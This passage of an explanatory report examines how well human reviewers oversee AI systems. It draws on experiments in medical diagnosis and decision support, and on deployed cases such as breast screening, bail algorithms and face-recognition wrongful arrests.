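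Her corrections removed 200 errors. Review therefore helps only if she wrongly overturns fewer than 200 of the 9,500 correct decisions, or about 2.1%. In general, if the system gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of the errors and overturns a share *w* of the correct decisions, review reduces the number of errors only if

*w* < *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*).

This limit gets stricter as the system improves. Here is the same reviewer, with her 40% and 4%, working on systems of different quality:

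| System's error rate | Errors in 10,000 decisions without review | Errors after review | Limit on wrongful overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 456 | 0.4% |
| 5% | 500 | 680 | 2.1% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 960 | 4.4% |
| 30% | 3,000 | 2,080 | 17.1% |

The reviewer cuts a poor system's errors by almost a third but more than quadruples a very good system's errors. Real reviewers would probably override a good system less often, so the table exaggerates the contrast. The table also treats all errors as equally bad. If the 500 errors were missed tumours, and a wrongful override only sent a healthy patient for another scan, finding 200 tumours could easily justify 380 extra scans.

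Overall accuracy after review does not show either of the reviewer's two rates. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review, therefore advises hospitals to record the doctor's initial decision, the system's result and the final decision, and to count both the corrections and the changes from correct to incorrect.

### A heart-sound classifier that gets worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors notice when a system starts to fail. They asked 48 people, 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Each recording came with a verdict that appeared to be from an AI system, which the researchers said had been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers had edited the verdicts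 by hand so that nine of the first ten were right, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

In the first block, participants got 81% right, less than the 90% they would have scored by always agreeing with the system. In the last block, all of the system's verdicts were wrong, and participants caught 58% of the errors.

Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the system's verdict, and their unaided accuracy stayed about the same throughout. From the second block onwards, participants who had the system's help did worse than this baseline. Although the system had failed completely, only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that it had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, 18 said that it had.

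Participants also became less confident in their own classifications, although they were no less accurate than before. Their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the system did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the machine.

The paper proposes two possible standards for successful oversight. The person and the system together should do better than the system alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. While the system was reliable, participants working with it failed to do better than the system alone. Once it became unreliable, they did worse than people working without it. A hospital that wants a safeguard against sudden failure needs oversight that meets the second standard. The system's opacity cannot explain why participants fell short of that standard, because they could replay each recording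 as often as they liked and did not need to know why the system had called it normal.

The results did not depend on participants' experience. Inexperience may still be part of the explanation, since nearly half reported no professional experience and only one in six had worked with digital heart recordings. But specialists have made similar mistakes in their own field. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

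### Better than the person, worse than the machine

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's advice, so most of these experiments tested something close to a final human check.

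Hedges' *g* allows comparison across such different tasks by dividing the difference between two average scores by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

The second result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both of them (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than leaving the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from a single research team show the difference. In both, the AI was right 73% of the time and the team used the same procedure:

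| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who could barely tell fake reviews from real ones had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong.

This result complicates the case for human oversight, since hospitals and banks often buy a system because it outperforms their staff. But an average standardised score gives a trivial mistake and a fatal one the same weight. A reviewer who lowers the average could still be worth having if she reliably stopped a few disasters, which these experiments were not designed to measure.

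The same team later reviewed studies of generative AI, which produces text or images. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had AI agents find the studies and extract the numbers from 420 papers, nearly all of them not in the earlier review. As in that review, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most researchers never measured the AI by itself. The team audited samples of just 30 papers at each stage, so some of the extracted numbers may be wrong, but the agreement with the earlier, conventional review makes the general result more credible.

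Trials of language models as advisers to doctors fit this pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of their 50 doctors access to a language model and left the rest with their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

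### Reviewing a skin-disease assistant

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate both of a reviewer's rates. The team built CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. Each of 46 doctors working in dermatology answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then again after seeing CORA's answer and citations.

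With CORA's help, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones. This is a clear gain for the doctors. The published counts also imply, however, that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%:

| | CORA was right | CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's final answer was right | 577 | 31 |
| Doctor's final answer was wrong | 67 | 61 |

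The doctors caught 31 of CORA's 92 errors (34%) but rejected 67 of its 644 correct answers (10%). They ended up with 128 errors, 36 more than CORA. To do no worse than CORA, they could have rejected at most 31 of its correct answers, just under 5%.

With CORA, the doctors made far fewer errors than they would have alone, but CORA alone would have made fewer still. The first comparison is the relevant one for a clinic where a doctor will answer the question anyway, and the second for a clinic that adds a doctor's approval to make an automated service safer. However, these were exam questions with one correct answer, and a doctor who can examine the patient has information that CORA lacks.

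### Do explanations help?

The AI Act requires that overseers be able to interpret a system's output, and many developers try to help them with post-hoc explanations. An explanation improves oversight if it makes reviewers better at telling wrong outputs from right ones. If it only makes the system more persuasive, reviewers will accept more of its correct advice and more of its mistakes.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with a model they had made defective on purpose. They showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants the records and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some predictions came from the defective model, which was systematically biased, and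 others from a reasonably accurate one. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation of each prediction, a heatmap over the X-ray showing which areas had influenced the model.

Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The AI changed this as follows, in percentage points:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

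With the biased model, the heatmaps recovered about two points, which was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a modest benefit is possible, but even a 7.2-point gain would not have offset the harm from the biased model.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps showed the fault by highlighting signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. The developers knew exactly what was wrong with this model, so being able to explain a model fully would not by itself make reviewers effective.

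A heatmap also adds little when the model is good. The literature review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Working alone, they were right 82.5% of the time. This rose to 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when a heatmap was added, but the second increase was not significant.

Written explanations carry more information, but they can also be more persuasive. Researchers at Harvard Business School ran a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened early-stage innovations. Evaluators who received written reasons followed the AI's recommendations more often than those who saw only the recommendations, but they did not choose better projects. The evaluators worked quickly, so they may not have had time to examine the reasons.

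*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. Explanations written by a language model worked best of the kinds of support tested, and were the only kind that let participants beat the model alone. With these explanations, participants agreed with 89.2% of the model's correct answers and recovered from 47.5% of its errors. It makes sense that written explanations would help with logic questions, because a reader can check each step of an argument against the question, which she cannot do with a forecast of default.

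Those two rates would still be poor for reviewing a good system. If participants had reviewed the 10,000 decisions in the opening example the same way, they would have left about 260 of the 500 errors in place and added more than 1,000 new ones.

Citations give a reviewer something outside the model to check, and CORA's were a useful sign of whether its answer was right. When most of the doctors who rated a question thought at least one source supported CORA's answer, that answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% for the other answers. But some wrong answers also came with citations that seemed to support them. Chanda and colleagues looked at the 48 cases in which the doctor had been right and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no supporting citation, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a citation supported CORA.

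The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so a doctor who already found CORA's answer plausible may have read the source more generously. Even so, a real guideline can mislead if it applies to a slightly different patient, and doctors in doubt are the least likely to have the knowledge needed to notice the mismatch.

### Explanations with feedback

The two meta-analyses seem to disagree about explanations. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect and suggested that researchers pay less attention to them. In the newer set of studies, they found larger gains over people working alone when the AI provided explanations. However, improving on people working alone is the easier standard, and the studies with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways.

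Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a possible reason for the weak results. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that a typical experiment consisted of one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

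When people received explanations but no feedback, the person and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With feedback, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.30) but too uncertain to rule out zero. Without the correct answers, reviewers can judge only whether an explanation sounds sensible. Seeing the answer after each case lets them learn which kinds of explanation accompany mistakes.

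This account is plausible, but only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, compared with 148 for explanations alone. No experiment in the set assigned feedback at random. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) supports part of the account. Participants who learned the correct answer after every question matched their reliance on a language model to its accuracy within a few rounds. The paper also points out that people usually consult such models about things they do not know, so they rarely get such feedback.

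Radiologists and loan officers seldom get prompt feedback either. A hospital could partly make up for this by training its radiologists on old scans with known outcomes, including some the network got wrong. A lender could train its loan officers this way only on loans it granted, because only those have known outcomes.

### Committing to a judgment first

If reviewers rely too much on a system because they see its answer before thinking about the case themselves, the obvious remedy is to hide the answer until they have recorded their own. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. It also appeals to people who care about accountability, because a reviewer who has already formed a view can give her own reasons for it.

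The heart-sound experiment tested this idea. Half of the participants saw the system's verdict first, and the other half saw it only after classifying the recording themselves. Schlicker and colleagues expected the second group to catch more errors, but classifying first did not improve results overall. In the last block, where the system was always wrong, participants who had classified first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who had seen the verdict first.

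With 24 people in each group and one very unusual block, this is weak evidence that committing first does harm. In that block the researchers had also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was broken, so it is unclear what participants were reacting to. It is more telling that people who had committed first gave up correct classifications, deferring to the machine even after doing the thinking that the remedy is supposed to ensure. The dermatology doctors also answered every question before they saw CORA's answer, and still abandoned some correct answers when CORA was wrong.

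Whether doctors consult an AI before or after forming their own opinion may matter less than whether they use it at all. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Both improved doctors' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but the trial did not show that doctors working with the AI did better than the AI alone.

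Committing to a judgment before seeing the software's recommendation also creates a record, which is useful even if accuracy does not improve. If a Californian insurer's doctor first judged a treatment necessary and refused it after seeing the recommendation, an inspector would have good reason to ask who made the decision. If her first judgment was also a refusal, she can defend the refusal without mentioning the software. Thousands of these records would show how often reviewers change right answers to wrong ones. Schlicker and colleagues add that assessing cases independently may help doctors keep their skills, although it takes longer.

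### Making the reviewer answer for the result

In 2000, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability makes people more careful when they monitor an automated system. Participants made fewer errors of omission and commission when held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

This is one of the more encouraging results for human oversight, but it applies only when reviewers are held accountable for the right thing. Poland's job centres held staff accountable for overriding the program but not for agreeing with it. If an employer requires a written justification for every override, the reviewer in the opening example might make half as many overrides of each kind. She would then correct 20% of the errors and overturn 2% of the correct decisions, leaving 590 errors. That is better than 680, but only because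 she overrides fewer decisions, and the people affected by the 100 errors she no longer corrects are worse off. If the employer instead punishes only the errors she misses, she may start to override anything doubtful. If she corrects 60% of the errors and overturns 8% of the correct decisions, there will be 960 errors.

An employer would therefore have to hold the reviewer accountable for both kinds of mistake, which it can do only if it eventually learns the right answer. If the evidence was not enough for anyone to catch the error, accountability will make her more anxious without improving her accuracy.

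Designers can also make a reviewer's work safer by limiting what she can do, but this may weaken her sense of responsibility. *Don't blame me* tested whether it does. In the experiment, 274 people recruited online watched videos from a delivery drone that ran into trouble ten times. Each time, they had up to seven seconds to choose among six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the participant's group. The correct action was always available in the first nine rounds, but in the tenth every action led to a crash.

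Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants with one action also made the most accurate decisions in the first nine rounds, because that action was always the right one. Reducing the choice from six actions to four or two did not improve accuracy, so in this experiment the only restriction that made the drone safer also reduced participants' sense of responsibility.

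The experiment also reveals a way to abuse oversight. A deployer could leave reviewers with two options, knowing that they cannot tell which is better, and the reviewers might still feel responsible for the result. Participants could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. A feeling of responsibility is therefore poor evidence that a reviewer has meaningful control, and it may even make her more willing to accept blame that belongs to someone else.

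### How far the laboratory resembles the job

Experimenters need errors to study, so they use systems that make a lot of them. Dratsch and colleagues' simulated product was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, the model in the LSAT experiment was wrong in 40%, and the heart-sound system was eventually wrong in every case. When a system is wrong this often, a reviewer can wrongly override many correct outputs and still reduce total errors, as the last row of the opening table shows. The same reviewer might increase total errors if the system were wrong once in a hundred cases. Reviewers probably also find it harder to stay alert for rare errors.

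Newer models make this problem worse. Goh and colleagues published their trial in 2024, and the heart-sound researchers recruited their participants in 2023 and 2024. If a hospital's current system makes fewer mistakes than the ones in these experiments, it would take fewer wrongful overrides to outweigh the errors its doctors correct.

The experimental setting could bias the results in either direction. Misreading an invented case harms no patient, so a doctor with a real one may take more care, order another test or ask a colleague. But she may also be tired, interrupted and behind schedule, whereas participants in the heart-sound experiment worked in a quiet room with good headphones. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models have used written cases or structured tasks rather than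 consultations that unfold as the doctor asks questions.

In practice, the reviewer may also affect the system's input. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators used an AI tool while scanning the same five patients with ultrasound. The tool's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, and the operators' decisions about whether to recommend a biopsy were no better with the tool than without it. Five patients are too few to estimate accuracy reliably, but an experiment that gives every participant the same finished image cannot detect how an operator's scanning affects the tool's accuracy.

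A session of 30 cases is also too short for reviewers to learn which errors a system tends to make. Staff who use a network for months might discover that it misses faint shadows behind the ribs and start to look there. They might also grow complacent or lose some of their own skill. The experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

Hospitals and agencies could test their own reviewers, as Green proposes, but they would need far more cases than a typical experiment uses. If a system is wrong once in a hundred cases, a test of 30 ordinary cases has about a three in four chance of containing no errors. Even 3,000 cases would contain only about 30 errors with which to estimate the reviewers' catch rate. They can get an answer sooner by planting known errors among the real cases, as long as they remove those errors before they reach a patient or an applicant.

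## Records from deployed systems: what happens on the job

### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally introduced errors of a kind that no agency would deliberately plant among real reports of child abuse. Workers at the county's hotline decide which reports to investigate. From August 2016, a program gave them a score from 1 to 20 that estimated, from county records, how likely a child was to be removed from home or reported again. If the risk of removal scored 18 or higher, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

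Some of the scores were wrong because queries to the county's database returned zeros in place of real values, so a family with a long record could appear to have none. Using data on 11,802 reports, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with the scores shown and with what the workers did. Green had this evaluation in mind when he allowed one exception to his doubts about reviewers.

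The workers did well when a score was too low. Among cases that showed a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, and about 30% of the rest. After visiting the families, social workers opened a case for more than half of the underscored ones, compared with 15% of the others. In the highest-risk group, where the supervisor rule should have applied, workers investigated about as many cases when the screen wrongly showed a low score as when it showed a high one.

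Workers did less well when a score was too high. They investigated 66% of all cases flagged under the supervisor rule, and 57% of those flagged by mistake. Some of the families flagged by mistake may have needed a visit anyway, since workers investigated about 45% of all cases. But the rule also made it easier to follow a mistaken flag than to reject it.

The workers had paid some attention to the program. After it arrived, they investigated 71% of the cases that belonged under the supervisor rule, up from 58%, while the overall investigation rate stayed the same.

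A worker could correct for a wrong score without realising it was wrong. She had heard the call and could open the same records that the program had misread. If she judged the case on those facts and gave the score only some weight, her decisions would follow the true risk more closely than the score did. She would also have her own reasons to give if asked.

The workers saw a score with no explanation, but technicians could trace the fault to the database queries, so this was not a case of a system that its developers could not explain. If the program had instead learned a false pattern from correct records, workers could not have caught the error by comparing wrong inputs with correct ones, though they would still have had the information from the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that these workers had learned to make decisions before the program existed, and that people hired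 later might not do as well. They are unsure whether an explanation of the score would have helped, because it might have exposed the zeros or it might have persuaded workers not to open the original records.

The visits by social workers are the best evidence that the hotline workers' judgment was good, since the corrected score is only an estimate. But a social worker visits only if the hotline worker decides to investigate. When the hotline worker wrongly drops a case, nobody visits, and the child may not appear in the data again.

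### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence in favour of a deployed system comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two groups. In the standard screening group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists read the highest-risk mammograms, about a tenth of the total, and one radiologist read each of the rest.

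Transpara uses deep learning, so even its developers cannot fully explain how it produces its results. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports that the developers trained and tested Transpara on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what the radiologists found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) reported the main result, the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

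| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000 women) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The radiologists did 44% less reading and found more cancers, and they called back about the same proportion of healthy women in both groups.

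The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in return for the reduced workload. They observed 12% fewer, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the AI method narrowly passed the test. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described the result as "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is too strong because chance could easily explain a difference of 11 cases.

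The two groups were almost equal in size, so their counts can be compared directly. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment for tumours that would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues favour the more hopeful reading. The extra invasive cancers were mainly small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the least aggressive growths inside the milk ducts did not increase. The trial did not set out to measure deaths.

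### What made an opaque program safe to use

Nobody in the Swedish trial needed to know why Transpara gave a particular score. A radiologist read every mammogram, so the program could not clear a woman by itself. It also marked suspicious areas on the riskier images, but radiologists looked at each image without the marks before switching them on. They could see the overall score from the start, so their first look was not fully independent. For the 1% of images with the highest risk, radiologists were told to call the woman back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues.

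The researchers also planned for failures. When the software failed to process 342 examinations, those women received the standard reading. Radiologists with two years' experience or less could not read examinations assigned to a single reader. After the first 80,000 women, the researchers checked whether screening with AI was finding more than three cancers per 1,000, their minimum for safety, and the rate was 6.1 per 1,000.

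Most importantly, the researchers eventually learned, in most cases, whether the person screened had cancer. A biopsy showed whether a suspicious shadow was cancer, and the regional cancer registry helped the researchers find cancers that screening had missed. They could therefore measure how well the whole arrangement worked without explaining any part of the network.

The trial tested one version of one program with one make of scanner, and a hospital that buys the software without the trial's experienced readers or follow-up has much weaker evidence that its screening is safe. Lång, who led the trial, understated what it involved when she told Lund University that getting started is "a rather low bar" because a hospital in principle only has to connect the software to its existing systems. Many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI in screening.

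The trial compared two complete arrangements and had no group screened by the program alone, so it cannot show how many of the program's mistakes the radiologists caught. A single radiologist who sees a low score might also check the images less carefully. A woman whose cancer appears a year after a clear result cannot learn why the program gave her a low score. The clinic can tell her how its method performed in a large trial, just as a doctor can tell a patient how well lithium works without fully explaining why.

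### Doctors who work without the AI again

The radiologists in Sweden rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read, so the same people worked with and without the program. If using the program made them worse at reading images without it, the trial would have overstated the AI group's advantage over the standard group. The trial could not check for this effect, but a colonoscopy study suggests that the possibility deserves attention.

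*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. The data came from four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022, according to Reiss in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*. The centres began routinely using AI to detect polyps in late 2021, and the researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after that change.

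The researchers measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. That means doctors found adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000, though the data are compatible with a drop of 16 to 105. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

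Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected overreliance on AI. Doctors who expect the program to point out polyps may search the screen less actively, and may keep doing so when they work without it. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so other changes at the centres that winter could have contributed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gave a similar warning to Science Media Centre Spain in *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The study also covered only a few months, so it cannot show whether the loss lasts.

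The researchers compared examinations done without the AI, so it makes no difference here whether its developers could explain it. Patients probably benefit while the AI is running. *Augmentation or erosion?* names colonoscopy and breast screening as the image-reading tasks with the strongest evidence for AI. But a hospital relies on its doctors' unaided skill when the program misses something or stops working. If routine use wears that skill down, the final human check becomes weaker the longer the hospital uses the program.

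### Judges who override bail recommendations

In the United States, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and in many places an algorithm recommends a decision, which the judge can override. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by the economists Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, compares judges' overrides with what would have happened if they had followed the algorithm. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* describes the data, which come from one American city and begin in October 2016.

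The study found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm and were also fairer.

Random overrides do more damage than they may seem to. Suppose the algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants, of whom 10 will fail to return to court. A judge who detains 20 of the 100 at random will, on average, detain 2 of those 10 and 18 people who would have returned. Wrong decisions rise from 10 to 26. When overrides are random, *c* and *w* in the formula given earlier are equal, so the overrides reduce errors only if the system is wrong more than half the time.

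The 10% show that a judge can have useful information that the algorithm lacks. A court could try to identify these judges and give the others less discretion, but it would need many cases per judge and a reliable way to tell good overrides from lucky ones.

This is hard to find out because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, just as a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The economists had to estimate what the jailed defendants would have done, so the 90% figure depends on their statistical methods. It also measures overrides against a narrow aim. A judge who releases a mother so that she can look after her children may accept a higher risk on purpose.

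None of this depends on whether the algorithm's developers can explain it. The judges' incentives may matter more. The economist Albright studied a period when judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient bail 30–40% more common. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that recommendations changed decisions in Kentucky even when the algorithm's risk predictions stayed the same, so the judges were not just responding to new information about the defendant.

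Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation protects judges from some of the consequences of their mistakes. A judge who follows it can point to it later if the defendant commits a crime. This is the reverse of a moral crumple zone, because some of the blame shifts from the person to the program. Judges may also have treated the recommendation as a statement of what the state wanted, which would produce the same results.

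In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who faced competitive elections. Just before an election, the judges were much more likely to follow algorithmic advice to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so the extra caution seems to have protected the judges' careers more than the public.

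### Face recognition and wrongful arrests

Police use face recognition to compare a picture of a suspect with a large collection of photographs. The software returns the most similar faces, each with a score. Modern systems learn from examples what makes faces similar, and their developers generally cannot say why two particular faces scored high. An officer does not need to know why, because he can find out where the person was at the time of the crime. Many departments therefore have a rule that a match is only a lead.

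Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, an American research group, counted at least 16 known wrongful arrests that followed a face recognition match, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* (September 2026). The grandmother, Angela Lipps, spent nearly six months in custody over bank thefts in North Dakota.

Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) reports that police in West Fargo ran the search that produced Lipps's name and sent the result to the neighbouring Fargo department. A detective there compared the bank's video with her driving licence and social media accounts. Fargo's police chief later said that his department did not use the technology and would not have allowed it. Lipps's lawyer eventually produced bank records showing that she had been making purchases in Tennessee. Her lawsuit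 alleges that West Fargo police had considered the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing else supported it.

The Fargo detective checked the software's match by looking at the faces himself, which added little because the software had already selected people who look alike. Suppose a collection holds 10 million faces, and the software mistakes a stranger for the suspect once in a million comparisons. If the suspect is not in the collection, a search will still return about ten strangers who resemble him. Bank records are much better evidence because they do not depend on the woman's appearance.

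The same weakness runs through several other cases:

| Person arrested | What police relied on besides the match | Who had paid by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kylese Perryman, Minnesota, 2021 | An investigator's comparison of photographs | The city of Bloomington |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit, 2023 | The victim picked her from a set of photographs | No reported payment |
| Jason Killinger, Reno, 2023 | Nothing: the officer disregarded his photo ID | The casino that ran the software |
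| Alain Vizcay Osorio, Kentucky case, 2025 | A detective's comparison of photographs | No reported payment |
| Angela Lipps, North Dakota case, 2025 | A detective's comparison of photographs | No reported payment |

CBS News reported in *Bloomington settles lawsuit with man wrongfully arrested due to facial recognition technology* that the city would pay the man, Perryman, and change how it alerts other agencies about a suspect. Perryman said in his suit that investigators had failed to arrange a line-up, contact eyewitnesses or notice that he had tattoos and the suspect did not.

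A line-up does not necessarily correct a false match. Woodruff's photograph was in one because of a face recognition search, and the carjacking victim picked it. The judge called her arrest troubling but dismissed her suit against the officer in August 2025, according to White, in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*. Her lawyer planned to appeal. Detroit had paid $300,000 the year before to a man wrongly accused of shoplifting. Its police may no longer arrest anyone based on a match alone, or on a photo line-up that a search produced. The second rule is more useful, because the resemblance that misleads the software can also mislead a witness.

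Rules help only if officers follow them. Osorio's case began when a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque in Florence, Kentucky. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that local police policy already treated face recognition as guidance that cannot justify an arrest without further investigation. In his sworn complaint, the detective wrote that he had found Osorio's photograph using "investigative tools" and did not mention the software. Osorio spent about two weeks in custody before he was released on bail. Prosecutors later dropped the case after he showed that he had been working in Nebraska.

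In November 2026, a federal judge allowed a man's wrongful-arrest suit against a detective over a face recognition match to continue. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the judge's view that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from being sued personally unless they broke clearly established law. The detective denies wrongdoing, and no court has yet decided what he did.

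In Reno, by contrast, the police had no policy on face recognition. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that a casino's software matched Killinger to a man the casino had banned. The arresting officer, a rookie, saw a driving licence with another name on it, telephoned his sergeant, and made the arrest on the sergeant's instruction. At a deposition in January 2026, the officer took full responsibility. He deserves some blame because he had the licence in his hand, but the department gave him neither a rule nor training and can hardly blame him alone.

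The casino has settled with Killinger, but the city's liability is still in dispute. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports that the casino's security director estimated that about 10% of alerts were false, while a former guard estimated up to half. Either figure should have made the police wary of arresting people on an alert alone.

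The reported payments in these cases came from cities and a casino, not from software vendors or individual officers. That could change, because Lipps is seeking punitive damages from the detective personally as well as damages from the city, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. Vendors have protection because they warn customers not to rely on a match without other evidence, as the complaint notes.

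The figure of 16 can't be converted into a rate, because nobody knows how many searches American police run or how often officers reject a bad match. The figure is also probably too low. An innocent person may never learn that software picked her out, and a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union told Fox News, in remarks repeated by Attack of the Fanboy, that police sometimes deliberately avoid making notes about it. A rule requiring officers to disclose every search would deal with this secrecy.

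### Lawyers and invented cases

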